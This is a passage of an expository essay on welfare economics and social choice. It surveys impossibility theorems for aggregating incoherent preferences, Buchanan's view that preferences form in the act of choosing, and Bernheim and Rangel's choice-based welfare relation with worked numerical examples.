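Any three of the four conditions can be met together. Majority voting meets all except monotonicity. Making Alice dictator meets all except the ban on dictators, and declaring every option equally good meets all except weak Pareto. Society could also follow Alice when both she and Bob have transitive preferences, and Bob otherwise, which meets all except independence of irrelevant alternatives.

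A critic would most naturally drop monotonicity. The majority's first ranking was transitive only because Carol's circular preferences happened to offset the disagreement between Alice and Bob, and it is hard to see why a good rule should preserve transitivity that arose by accident. Monotonicity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Miller and Rachmilevitch show that the impossibility remains if we replace it with the requirement that coherent individuals always produce a transitive social preference. That requirement is essentially Arrow's, so anyone who already rejects it has little reason to accept monotonicity.

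Miller and Rachmilevitch argue in its favour that someone could manipulate a group by helping its members correct their mistakes. This could happen in practice, since people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment often repaired their intransitive choices. But as Condorcet knew, majority preferences can be circular even when every voter's preferences are coherent, and an outsider can exploit that circle too. The risk comes from majority voting in general, and Carol's repair is only one way it can arise.

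If we require only that society's strict preferences contain no circle when no individual's do, a rule exists that meets the other three conditions. It ranks x above y when everybody strictly prefers x, and otherwise ranks them equally. But it rarely ranks one option above another. With Alice, Bob and the repaired Carol, it ranks all three options equally.

Miller and Rachmilevitch's theorem circulated as a University of Haifa working paper. Later work has shown how much a group can do when neither its members' choices nor its own have to be coherent. Sandroni (2014), in *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices*, replaces the weak axiom of revealed preference with a looser condition. If someone picks x when only x and y are available, and also picks x from a larger menu that contains both, they must not pick y from any menu that includes x and y and is part of the larger one. The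 diner whose order changed when frogs' legs were on the menu meets this condition.

Sandroni builds a rule for people like this diner. Suppose the diner and a companion order one dish to share. The diner decides, unless his pick from the full menu contradicts one of his own picks from a smaller menu and the companion's does not. The diner picks chicken when the only options are chicken and steak, but he would pick steak from the full menu. Because those picks contradict each other, they get chicken if the companion would pick it from the full menu. Their joint orders can be consistent even if the companion's own choices contradict each other too.

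The rule has no dictator and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. If both people's choices meet the looser condition, their joint choices do too. But the rule is hardly fair, since the diner decides every choice between two dishes. Sandroni also proves that, with two people and at least four options, no rule of this type can guarantee each person at least one menu on which that person always decides. *A Comment on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Sandroni and Sandroni, 2021) extends the positive result to almost any condition weaker than the weak axiom.

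Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give up transitivity but allow society to choose lotteries. They use utility functions φ that assign a number to each *pair* of options instead of each option. A positive number means that the voter prefers the first option of the pair, so we can represent Carol's original circle by setting φ(x,z), φ(z,y) and φ(y,x) to 1.

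Suppose each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to yield the better option when we draw once from each. Brandl and Brandt prove that exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions and treats everybody alike. This rule adds up the pair numbers, which amounts to counting votes for and against. Before Carol's repair, it picks x, which wins both its votes. After the repair, it picks the lottery that gives each option a one-third chance, because no other lottery beats it. So the group always has something to choose, but its preferences may still be circular, in which case they give no ranking. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel.

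### Aggregating sets of utility functions

Because Ann has two frames, economists need to represent her instead by a set of utility functions. They can say that she prefers one option to another only if every function gives the first higher utility. If the functions rank two options differently, economists leave those options unranked, so her preference is transitive but incomplete.

A person might be represented by several utility functions because they cannot compare some options, are unsure of their tastes, have several "selves", or have a single function that the official has too little information to identify (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2012, *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*). The mathematics is the same in every case, but more data would help only in the last.

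A weaker form of Harsanyi's theorem still holds. In the version by Danan and colleagues that keeps the Pareto condition, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. The official may choose both the functions and the weights. With equal weights, the official could rank x above y by using Ann's first function, or y above x by using her second. Both rankings are complete and respect every preference that Ann and Ben share.

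Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, narrow this freedom. Suppose some people prefer A to B and the rest can't decide. The Pareto condition doesn't apply here, but since nobody ranks B at least as high as A, Kurata and Nakamura require that society not rank it that way either. They assume that everybody's functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes, and prove that society must then have a weighted sum for every combination of individual functions. The official can no longer discard Ann's second frame while keeping her first in the sum. But the weights may be zero, so the official can still ignore Ann altogether and follow Ben. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who are also unsure of the probabilities, and concludes that some people's tastes must then drop out of the sum, even if everybody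 shares the same beliefs.

Kurata and Nakamura's condition often prevents society from having a complete ranking. Suppose Ann prefers p to q and q to r, but cannot compare s with anything. Ben prefers r to s and s to p, but cannot compare q with anything. Neither thinks q is at least as good as p, so a complete social ranking would have to place p above q. For the same reason, it would have to place q above r, r above s, and s above p, which would make the ranking circular.

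In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) shows that this problem persists in larger groups. Suppose society prefers x to y whenever one person can't compare them and everyone else prefers x. Then some combinations of individual preferences will make society's preferences circular. To avoid this, society must sometimes let one person who can't compare two options block a preference that everyone else shares.

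All these versions of Harsanyi's theorem take one set of people with fixed preferences, so the official could change everybody's weights if Ann's preferences changed. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, looked for a single rule that covers all possible utility functions and compares x with y using only people's utilities for x and y. Given Harsanyi's other conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum with the same weights whatever people's utility functions are. Such a positive result is unusual in a field with many impossibility theorems, but Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves that it fails when people have sets of utility functions.

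No rule for forming society's preferences meets all five of Danan's conditions. First, society is indifferent between two options if every utility function of every person gives them equal utility. Second, society's comparison of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Third, society's preferences are complete. Fourth, they satisfy independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing lotteries. Fifth, society is not always indifferent between all options.

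Ann's difference u(x) − u(y) is 2 in one frame and −1 in the other. Danan's sets include all averages of the functions in them, so Ann's difference can be anything from −1 to 2. Ben's is exactly −1. Danan derives from the conditions that society's comparison of x and y depends only on these ranges of differences, and that if society finds x at least as good as y for some ranges, it still does after the ranges shrink.

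If we widen both ranges until they are symmetric around zero, Ann's runs from −2 to 2 and Ben's from −1 to 1. Comparing x with y is then exactly like comparing y with x, so society, which must compare them somehow, must be indifferent. It remains indifferent when we shrink the ranges back to where they started. The same argument works for any two options and any group of people, so society is indifferent between all options, which the last condition forbids.

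Danan gives up either completeness or independence. Without completeness, society can prefer one option to another only when all the relevant weighted sums agree. Ann and Ben's sums disagree, so x and y stay unranked. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) similarly reports that Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete preferences as such, but that the dictatorship result holds again if every preference, including society's, must have a best or a worst option.

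Without independence, society can be cautious and rate each option by the lowest utility each person might get from it. In the simplest version of this rule, x gets 1 from Ann and 1 from Ben, while y gets 1 and 2, so y wins 3 to 2. Danan also describes a two-stage procedure in which society uses the cautious rule only where the sums disagree.

The cautious rule always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on numbers that Ann's choices do not reveal. If we add 2 to both of her utilities in the second frame, x gets 3 and y gets 4, but her choices in that frame and the ranking by the sum stay the same. Her lowest utility is now 3 for x and still 1 for y, so the cautious rule ranks x above y, by 4 to 3. To use this rule, an official must know how well off Ann is in one frame compared with the other.

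Danan's impossibility also depends on the rule taking Ann's utility functions as an unlabelled set, with no record of which function came from which frame. An official who keeps the labels can treat Ann in the first frame and Ann in the second as two separate people and apply Mongin's theorem to them and Ben. A weighted sum then meets all the conditions again, with one weight for each of Ann's frames. But those weights are the w and 1 − w from before, and the official still has to justify them by something other than Ann's choices.

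## Buchanan's argument that utility functions do not exist before choice

Danan's official has to weight Ann's two frames without any help from her choices, but Ann at least has a utility function for each frame. James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1986, thought that people form their preferences in the act of choosing and have no utility function beforehand. If he was right, an official can't add up people's utilities before they choose, even if those people are perfectly consistent.

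### An all-knowing planner

Buchanan's *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) responds to an essay by Norman Barry on spontaneous order, meaning order that nobody designed, such as the pattern of prices and trades in a market. Barry had remarked that such patterns look like the work of "some omniscient designing mind". Economists often say something similar to convey how well markets coordinate people. Buchanan objected to the comparison because it implies that a good enough designer could do without the market.

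1. To match a market's result without any trading, a designer needs every participant's utility function, along with the facts about resources and technology.
2. People do not carry such functions around with them. They face real choices, and they don't know what they will choose until they are in the process of trading.
3. After they have chosen, an observer can describe their choices as if they had maximised some function.
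4. The choosing itself produced that function. Without the trading, there would be no such function.
5. So before anyone trades, even an all-knowing designer lacks the data to work out the result.
6. The result therefore does not exist as a target apart from the trading, and nobody can judge a market by how close it comes to that target.

Buchanan calls the designer's task "logically impossible", unless we are prepared to deny free will.

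Buchanan's objection to central planning differs from the more familiar one, made famous by Friedrich Hayek, that the planner lacks information. Suppose Ben has ten jars of honey and Carla has ten loaves of bread. On Hayek's argument, only Ben knows how much bread he would want for a jar, and only Carla knows how much she would give. The planner would struggle to collect these facts, while the market uses them well without anyone collecting them. A planner with a perfect questionnaire could do as well as the market. On Buchanan's argument, the questionnaire wouldn't help, because Ben has no rate of exchange between honey and bread until Carla makes him an offer and he has to decide, so any earlier answer would be a guess about what he will do.

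Step 3 overstates what utility functions can describe, since none fits circular choices, even after the fact. Buchanan could reply that each choice has its own function. He wrote in 1979 that people maximise nothing "that remains stable for more than the logical moment of analysis" (quoted by Rizzo (2013) in *James M. Buchanan*). But then each function only repeats what the person picked, and an economist can't use it to evaluate anything else.

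### No ranking for society, and none for the person

Buchanan's doubts began with society's preferences. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), he objected to Arrow's requirement that society's ranking be complete and transitive, like a rational person's. "But why should this sort of rationality be expected?" he asked, in a passage that the economist Robert Sugden quotes in *What should economists do now?* Buchanan thought that calling a group rational or irrational gives it "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components".

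Arrow saw a cycle like the one in the village's votes as a failure of majority voting. Buchanan held that only the three voters had preferences, so the cycle could not show that the village's preferences were inconsistent. He later added, in an essay reprinted in *Moral Science and Moral Order* (2001), that nobody chooses the outcome of a vote. Each resident chooses how to vote, and the voting rule turns the votes into a result. So it makes sense to ask whether Ann's votes are consistent with one another, but not whether the results are.

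This is persuasive against anyone who thinks of society as a large person. But there are other reasons to dislike a cycle. The village has to build something, and if majorities cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide what gets built. Ann can object to that without believing in a group mind. The editors of *Moral Science and Moral Order* also acknowledge that many people form judgements about what would be best for the community, and that these may strongly affect how they vote. Harsanyi's official could be a citizen forming such a judgement, and because her ranking belongs to one person, we can reasonably ask it to be consistent.

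Buchanan's 1954 argument doesn't require any doubts about individual preferences. He raised those doubts in the 1960s and took them furthest in *Natural and Artifactual Man* (1979), which contrasts two views of human beings, as animals whose behaviour a scientist can predict and as partly their own creations, or artefacts. His main example is education. Someone who spends time and money on learning is seeking a higher income to spend on things she already wants, but she is also "investing in becoming a different person", who will have a different utility function. The phrase comes from Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), a collection of quotations from the essay. *Economics as moral exchange* (Brough and Simmons, 2023) mentions two more of Buchanan's examples, deciding to lose weight and deciding to stop smoking.

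Suppose Ann is considering a year of music lessons. She now prefers pop concerts to string quartets, and she expects the lessons to reverse this. The lessons are a waste of money by her present tastes in music, but they may be well worth the price by the tastes they would give her. An economist might try to avoid this difficulty by having her rank whole lives, one with the lessons and the quartets and one without either, which works if she already has such a ranking. Buchanan claims that often she doesn't, because she has yet to find out what sort of person she will want to be. He concludes that a person wants liberty "to become the man he wants to become", rather than to maximise utility.

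### Exchange and agreement in place of a social welfare function

In Buchanan's view, economists who recommend whatever maximises social welfare are advising an imaginary benevolent despot, a criticism he took from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan point out in *The Myth of Benevolence*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*, that even a person who cares about someone else's well-being acts on his own view of it, which cannot be the other person's view.

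Buchanan wanted economists to study exchange instead. In his 1964 essay *What Should Economists Do?*, he wrote that the market "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". It is people trading with one another as they choose. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) contrasts Buchanan's view of efficiency with Samuelson's. Samuelson treated a Pareto optimum as something a government could in principle impose. For Buchanan, a Pareto optimum emerges from the exchanges people make, and we recognise it when they find no further exchange that they all want.

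The same idea covers goods that people have to share. As Sugden explains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a reply to critics of his 2018 book, Buchanan followed Wicksell in treating what to provide and who pays for it as a single question. Suppose the park costs £900. To have it instead of the empty plot, Ann would pay up to £500, Ben up to £200 and Carla up to £300. If the village charges everyone £300, Ben refuses. If it charges Ann £450, Ben £175 and Carla £275, all three can agree without anyone comparing Ann's utility with Carla's. If the residents don't know their own limits until they bargain, as Buchanan's later argument implies, only bargaining will show whether they can agree.

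Requiring unanimity has drawbacks. The pool might also win unanimous support if its cost were divided differently, and then the test would not settle which to build. Ben could pretend that the park is worth only £100 to him and hold out for a smaller share of the cost. Anyone who prefers the plot empty can block any proposal to build on it.

Partly for such reasons, Buchanan looked for agreement on rules more than on individual decisions. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which he wrote with Gordon Tullock, treats collective choice as the many-person equivalent of market exchange. The residents might all agree to decide small projects by majority vote, because each expects to do better over the years under that rule than by bargaining over each one. Ben may then lose the vote on the park, but under a rule he agreed to. Buchanan asks whether the people who live under a rule would agree to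 it, and accepts what they do under it, whereas a social welfare function ranks the parks, libraries and pools themselves.

### Creative choice and the choice of rules

Buchanan and Vanberg (2002), in *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism*, gave a more careful version of the 1982 note's argument. They begin with the textbook economy, which has fixed preferences, resources and technology. These determine the most value the economy could produce, and the only question is which institutions get closest to it. People in this economy choose *reactively*. If it rains less, farmers change their crops and shoppers change what they buy, and an economist can predict roughly how.

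*Creative* choices change what people want or what they can make, and so change the maximum. Buchanan and Vanberg take the idea from the economist George Shackle, who held that every choice creates a future that did not exist before. They think Shackle may have gone too far, because many people in a market only react to what others do, and the textbook may describe them well. But anybody can choose creatively, and if some people do, there is no fixed scale on which to compare a market economy with a planned one.

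Buchanan and Vanberg conclude that we should evaluate an economy's rules, not its results. In a market, people may change occupation, move house, start a firm or buy something else. A central plan has to predict results, so it leaves people little room to do what the planners did not foresee. Even a planned economy of perfect altruists who knew everything about the present would stagnate, they argue, because nobody could know the future. In their view, a good set of rules lets people experiment, limits how they do it, and includes some way of selecting the experiments that serve their interests. People should also be able to revise the rules, since nobody knows the best ones in advance.

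Buchanan and Vanberg write that different institutions produce "incomparable patterns of results", yet they predict that planning leads to stagnation and failure, which sounds very much like a comparison of results. They also want rules that respond to people's interests, and say that we can often identify general criteria for a good solution before we know what it will be. That seems right, since patients want a cure before anyone has invented the drug. But if people's interests are definite enough to select among experiments, a planner could at least try to learn about them. Buchanan and Vanberg can still say that the members should do the judging.

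### Does creative choice rule out a utility function?

The 1982 argument is weakest where it moves from what the participants don't know to what the designer can't know. Suppose Ben has never tasted quince jam. He can't say how much honey he would give for a jar, and he will find out only when he tries some. But his palate may already settle the answer, and an all-knowing designer could then know it before Ben did. To get to step 5, Buchanan needs the stronger claim that nothing yet settles what Ben will choose. He relies on free will for this, so readers who think that a choice can be both free and predictable have no reason to accept the claim.

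Sugden gives himself as an example. Over five years he had hundreds of opportunities to choose between coffee and Coke, and as far as he can remember he always chose coffee. Anybody could have predicted this, yet he never felt compelled, since he could have had a Coke and just didn't want one. Sugden takes autonomy to be this sense of being the cause of one's own actions, which doesn't require being unpredictable.

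Even if people have no preference before they choose, a designer might still predict what they will do. The students whom Ariely and colleagues asked about wine may well have had no price in mind beforehand, but anyone who knew their social security numbers could have predicted their offers better than by guessing. A designer with a complete theory of psychology could predict how each person would respond to each offer in a day's trading, and that evening give everyone the goods they would have ended up with. That would reproduce the market's result without using a fixed utility function. So step 5 doesn't follow from the absence of such functions unless people's choices are also unpredictable in principle.

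Step 6 is easier to defend. The designer in this example has only copied the market. If what people want depends on the offers they happen to receive, a different sequence of offers could have led to a different result, and people's earlier tastes don't determine which result is efficient. The experiments on frames give Buchanan some support. Sugden notes the irony that this support comes from psychologists who predict behaviour using the methods of natural science, which Buchanan thought could not capture genuine choice.

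The evidence is mixed on how often this applies. The Dutch households that Choi and colleagues studied came fairly close to maximising a utility function. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up their preferences afresh every time, and easier to reconcile with the 2002 view that most choices are reactive and some are not. Buchanan and Vanberg are most convincing about inventions, because nobody can know today what somebody will discover tomorrow. This is a reason to expect surprises in technology, but it has less bearing on whether Ben already knows how he feels about honey.

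### What makes an exchange beneficial

Economists normally say that Ben and Carla both gain when they swap honey for bread, because Ben preferred the bread and Carla preferred the honey. Buchanan also says that they both gain, and in 1964 he called mutual advantage from cooperation the "one important truth" of economics. But if Ben's preference for the bread formed only when he agreed to the swap, it isn't independent evidence that the swap was good for him, and calling the swap "mutually beneficial" means only that it was voluntary.

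Rizzo tries to free Buchanan's argument from this circularity. Rizzo argues that preferring and choosing are different because a person moves from indecision to decision over time, and the choice expresses what that process has produced. On this view, the exchange is justified because both parties consented, and consent matters because it expresses their autonomy, whether or not it satisfies any preference they had before. Rizzo compares this with a patient's consent to treatment. Many patients have no settled view of the options until they have to decide, but doctors still need their consent.

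This explains why it would be wrong to force the swap on Ben, but it doesn't show that the swap leaves him better off. If he regrets it on Sunday, his wish then contradicts his choice on Saturday, and on Buchanan's view we have nothing else to use to decide between them. Rizzo accepts that the case for consent rests on valuing autonomy, and replies that the usual case for satisfying preferences also rests on a value judgement. That is fair, but economists who adopt this reply should stop presenting voluntary exchange as evidence of welfare gains.

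Frames are a problem for consent as well as for preferences. Suppose Ann signs an agreement if the form describes her share of the park as a saving, but refuses if it describes the same sum as a cost. Whoever words the form then decides whether she consents. Rizzo answers that a frame influences people only if they accept it, and that they can choose among frames or invent their own. People can sometimes do this, but the students in the wine experiment probably did not accept their social security numbers as a guide to the wine's value.

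### Voters who reject markets

An exchange needs only the consent of the people who make it. If a restaurant starts buying Ben's honey, the price may rise for Carla, who did not agree to the trade. Sugden therefore doubts Buchanan and Tullock's suggestion that markets work as if by unanimous agreement. For Buchanan, the agreement has to come earlier, when people accept the rules that allow such trades.

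Buchanan and Sugden are both classical liberals who want to leave a great deal to markets, and both say that institutions should rest on the agreement of the people who live under them. Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's community of advantage*, object that people may not agree to leave so much to markets. Few people vote for classical-liberal economic policies. Brennan and Kliemt explain this by distinguishing the preferences people express in elections from those they act on in markets. The residents of a small town might vote to keep a hypermarket out, to protect their traditional shops, and then shop there if it opens anyway.

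Sugden finds the distinction convincing but denies that it undermines his position. He is advising citizens that suitably regulated markets tend to serve their interests, and he does not want anybody to impose markets without democratic approval. He grants that he is addressing people as buyers and sellers, which he considers natural for an economist. He says that neither kind of preference is more authoritative than the other.

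The reply clears Sugden of inconsistency but weakens the case for markets. If the townspeople's votes have as much authority as their shopping, and they vote to keep the hypermarket out, the advice has failed to persuade them. Buchanan can't discount the votes as easily as Sugden can, because he makes agreement on rules the standard, and people reach such agreements as voters. The townspeople also reverse their choice between two frames, the polling booth and the high street. Buchanan moved from outcomes to rules partly to avoid asking what people really prefer, but the same question arises when people choose the rules.

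### Liberty without self-creation

Sugden has learned more from Buchanan than most economists have. His proposal to judge institutions by the opportunities they give people develops Buchanan's idea that each person has an interest in keeping their options open. But Sugden rejects the 1979 essay's account of why liberty matters.

Sugden bases his objection on Buchanan's own method. If institutions need everyone's agreement, an argument for liberty has to give each citizen a reason he or she can accept. An account that ties the value of liberty to unpredictability gives no such reason to people who think their choices are predictable, or to people who have no wish to remake themselves. When Sugden went to university at eighteen, he looked forward to escaping his parents and teachers, to intellectual challenges and to a comfortable career. He never thought of it as a way to change his preferences.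 If anyone had told him he ought to be improving them, he could have answered that this was for him to decide.

Sugden also fears that planners might misuse the essay. If liberty is valuable because people use it to create themselves, a planner could argue that it is wasted on people with settled habits or who make no effort to improve. And if Buchanan praises people who restrict their own future choices, a planner may conclude that everyone secretly wants restrictions. Sugden does not accuse Buchanan of wanting this. He suggests treating the essay as Buchanan's personal picture of a good society, which other citizens are free to reject.

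The justification Sugden prefers also comes from Buchanan. Describing his own youthful politics, Buchanan recalled the rattlesnake banner of the American War of Independence and its motto, "Don't tread on me". People who feel this way want to be free and don't think they owe anybody an explanation. More citizens probably share that attitude than Buchanan's enthusiasm for self-creation. But not everyone does, and the motto gives a person who would gladly let somebody else make some of her decisions no more reason to value liberty than the essay does.

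## Bernheim and Rangel's rule: keep only the comparisons that choice never contradicts

Buchanan wanted economists to stop ranking outcomes on other people's behalf. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that economists can still do this even if nobody has a utility function. In their view, economists should rank one option above another only when the person's choices never contradict that ranking. Like Little, Bernheim and Rangel treat choice as the standard for welfare.

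### Options, frames and the choices that count

An option can be a good, a lottery or a whole lifetime of consumption. A choice situation is a menu of options together with a frame, which Bernheim and Rangel call an "ancillary condition". If Ann chooses between the park and the library on a form that lists the park first, that is one choice situation, and reversing the order of the two projects makes another. For each situation, the analyst needs to know what Ann would be willing to choose, either from observing her or from predicting it with a psychological theory. It doesn't matter whether she weighs reasons, follows a checklist or just reacts to a cue.

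The analyst may have grounds for ignoring some of Ann's choices. The rest make up the *welfare-relevant domain*. Other economists had often discarded choices until those left fit a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's method works even if the remaining choices conflict, so an analyst can insist on a good reason for discarding each choice.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu of options appears in the domain in at least one frame, and that the person is always willing to choose something from it.

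### The unambiguous choice relation

Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in any situation in the domain where x is available. If she sometimes chooses x when y is available, and sometimes y when x is available, the two are unranked. For someone with coherent preferences, P* is the same as ordinary strict preference.

Suppose a student would pay up to $9 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number, up to $28 after seeing a high one, and up to some amount in between after other numbers. If the wine costs $5, she buys it whatever number she has seen, so the wine ranks above the $5. If it costs $40, she never buys it, so the $40 ranks above the wine. If it costs $15, her choice depends on the number, so the wine and the $15 are unranked.

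This person has a utility function in each frame and can face any menu in any frame, so x P* y holds exactly when x has the higher utility in every frame. Economists had sometimes used this test by imagining a person as several "selves" who must all agree. Bernheim and Rangel reach it without assuming multiple selves or having to decide how much weight each frame deserves.

Their first example concerns a person who has no ranking even in a single frame:

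| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

The person's choices between pairs form a cycle. He never picks b when a is available, or c when b is available, so P* ranks a above b and b above c. But he picks c from the menu of a and c, and a from the menu of all three, so P* leaves a and c unranked. P* is therefore not always transitive, and an economist who assumed it was would rank a above c, contradicting the person's choice of c over a.

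An option is an *individual welfare optimum* on a menu if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. On the menu of all three options, only a is an optimum. On the menu of a and c, both are, although the person always picks c from it. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with the example of a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. Buying nothing could be best for him, because he chose it from the long menu, or strawberry could be, because he chose it whenever the decision was simple. His choices don't show which is right, so both options remain optima.

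### Why P* has no circles

Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. If all three options are on one menu, the person can't pick b because a is there, or c because b is there, or a because c is there. But she must be willing to pick something, so the three comparisons can't all hold. The same argument rules out cycles among any finite number of options, so every finite menu has at least one optimum.

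The argument requires the domain to include the menu of all three options. If the domain in the example contained only pairs, P* would form a cycle and no option would be an optimum on the full menu. An analyst who has only choices between two options therefore can't rely on P*, even though such choices may look like the cleanest evidence. Tversky's students, for instance, saw only two gambles at a time, so the analyst would also have to find out, or predict, what they would pick from larger menus.

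Bernheim and Rangel prove slightly more than this. An option x is "no worse than" y if, whenever both are available and the person is willing to choose y, they are also willing to choose x. A chain of "no worse than" comparisons that includes at least one P* comparison can't lead back to its starting point. An official who follows these comparisons therefore can't become a "money pump", someone who pays for a series of supposed improvements and ends up where they began.

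### The most that a relation can rank without overruling a choice

A relation never overrules a choice if, whenever the person chooses an option from a menu in the domain, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. A relation that ranks nothing passes this test. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* ranks more pairs than any other relation that passes.

Suppose another relation ranks x above y and P* does not. Then in some situation the person chooses y when she could have had x, because otherwise P* would also rank x above y. The other relation implies that she would have been better off with x, so it contradicts her choice. A relation that never contradicts her choices can therefore rank x above y only if P* does.

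It follows that no policy can improve on a choice in the domain. A government that believes a new default for pension saving makes people better off must first justify excluding the choices they made under the old default.

### Choices that change with time

Many people would rather have a small reward today than a larger one later, but prefer the larger one if both are some way off. The usual model of this has two discount factors. One, δ, applies to each period of delay. The other, β, applies once to everything that isn't immediate. At date t, the person chooses as if she were maximising

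Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where u(cₜ) is the utility of what she consumes at date t.

Let β be 0.7 and δ be 0.99, and let utility equal the number of euros consumed. The person compares €10 now with €x two periods from now. Today she values the later payment at 0.7 × 0.99² × x, or about 0.686x, so she chooses it over the €10 if x is above 14.58. One period earlier, β would have applied to both payments, and she would have preferred the later one if x was above 10.20. Many economists use this lower figure, because their *long-run criterion* leaves out β and discounts only by δ.

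Bernheim and Rangel treat the way she makes the decision as a frame. She may commit herself today, or she may decide in stages. They assume that she correctly foresees her own later choices, and they count every choice as welfare-relevant. One consumption path then ranks above another exactly when W₁ for the first is greater than U₁ for the second, where

W₁ = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + …

For the later payment, W₁ is (0.7 × 0.99)² × x, or about 0.480x, so the later payment ranks above €10 now only if x is above 20.82. The €10 ranks above the later payment only if 10 is greater than 0.686x, so x must be below 14.58. If x is between 14.58 and 20.82, the two are unranked.

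To see why, let x be 18. If she can commit today, she takes the €18, which is worth €12.35 to her now. But suppose she can't commit, and if she waits, somebody will offer her an immediate €13 next period in place of the €18. By then the €18 will be worth 0.693 × 18, or €12.47, so she will accept the €13. Today, €13 next period is worth only €9.01. She foresees this and takes the €10, even though she could have had the €18. If x were 22, an offer next period would have to be at least €15.25 for her to accept it. That is worth €10.57 today, more than €10, so she would wait, and no such offer could make her take the €10.

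The unranked range also depends on the earliest date at which she can choose. If she could have decided one period earlier, the same formula leaves the two payments unranked from 10.20 to 20.82. The earlier date adds choices in favour of waiting, which conflict with those she makes when the €10 is immediate.

Bernheim notes the stranger result that more consumption in every period need not rank higher. In our example, €21 does not rank above €20 when both arrive two periods from now, because 0.480 × 21 is less than 0.686 × 20. The larger amount would have to exceed €28.57 to rank above the €20. Today, the person might commit to the €20 to avoid a temptation that would come with the €21.

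Bernheim replies that anyone who finds this absurd must think such staged choices are poor evidence of welfare, and should say so and exclude them. If we count only choices that settle everything at a single date, the unranked range in the first comparison disappears. Only today's choices can include €10 today, so the ranking switches at 14.58. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under this restriction and with an ordinary lifetime budget, the only optimum is the plan the person would commit to at the first date. If the first period is short, this plan is close to what the long-run criterion recommends, because β affects all later periods equally.

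### How much compensation is enough

Governments often want to know how much money would make up for a change such as a price rise. For someone with coherent preferences, there is a single answer. Bernheim and Rangel instead give an upper and a lower bound. The new situation is guaranteed to rank above the old one if the payment is above the upper bound, and below the old one if the payment is below the lower bound. For payments in between, neither ranking is guaranteed.

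Suppose Ben buys six bottles of wine a month at €4 each. When the price rises to €6, he buys four, and he would still buy four if he had a little more money. He spends €24 either way, so he only needs compensation for the two bottles he gives up. In his usual shop, those two bottles are worth €10 to him, so an economist with data only from the shop would report €10. Across all the frames in the domain, however, they are worth anything from €8 to €15 to him. A payment above €15 therefore leaves him unambiguously better off than before the price rise, and one below €8 leaves him unambiguously worse off.

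If only the frame changes, the upper bound is never below zero and the lower bound is never above it. So a change of wording or default alone can't count as an unambiguous gain or loss. The bounds for a series of changes may not add up to the bounds for all the changes together. Bernheim and Rangel don't see this as a problem, because an official who wants to compensate somebody for several changes should consider them all at once.

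### Markets with inconsistent consumers

An outcome is a *generalised Pareto optimum* if no feasible alternative ranks above it by P* for everybody. One always exists, because if Ann chooses from all the feasible outcomes, nothing ranks above her choice for her, so nothing can rank above it for everyone. We don't need a utility function for Ann, or weights for comparing her with Ben.

The usual proof that competitive markets lead to a Pareto optimum assumes that consumers have coherent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel show that, if all choices count as welfare-relevant, competitive markets lead to a generalised Pareto optimum however consumers choose.

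In the simplest case, Ben has ten jars of honey, Carla has ten loaves, and they trade at one jar per loaf. Valued in jars, the goods are worth twenty in total, and each person can afford any bundle worth up to ten. Suppose P* ranked some other division of the goods above the market's division for both of them. Ben could not have afforded his share of that division, because otherwise he would have chosen his market bundle when that share was available, and P* would not rank the share higher. So his share is worth more than ten jars, and by the same argument so is Carla's. Together the shares would be worth more than twenty jars, which is impossible because all the goods are worth only twenty.

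When firms also produce goods, the total is no longer fixed. But if firms maximise their profits, no other production plan is worth more at market prices, and the rest of the proof is the same. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the theorem depends on how firms behave and hardly at all on how consumers behave.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary market failures such as pollution. It can also fail if the analyst excludes some choices, because if Ben bought his bread in an excluded frame, the purchase is no longer evidence against the alternative. Bernheim and Rangel argued in earlier work that this can happen with addiction, when cues such as the sight of a drug distort an addict's judgement.

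The theorem supports markets less than it seems to. Suppose that for any two divisions of the goods, Ben will choose either one, depending on the frame. Then P* doesn't rank any division above another for him, so no division can rank above another for everybody. Every division of the honey and the bread is therefore a generalised Pareto optimum, including the one the market produces. Less extreme inconsistency also adds optima.

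### When P* ranks very little

The same problem arises for one person. Tversky's student usually chose gamble a over b, but not always. If every trial counts, a single choice of b is enough for P* to leave the two unranked, just as it would if he had tossed a coin each time.

Time-inconsistent choices can remove almost all of these comparisons. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and there is practically no other discounting. To rank above €10 now, a payment in 30 days would have to exceed €46, and a payment in a year €1.3 billion. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods, P* may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

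Their first reply is that P* ranks many options when inconsistencies are small. They prove that as a person's choices approach those that would maximise some utility function, P* approaches the ranking given by that function, and the two bounds on compensation approach the usual single figure. In the payment example, both thresholds move towards 10.20 as β approaches 1. But the theorem applies only if the person always ends up with something close to the best option. It doesn't cover someone who makes a terrible choice once in a thousand times, even if she is otherwise consistent.

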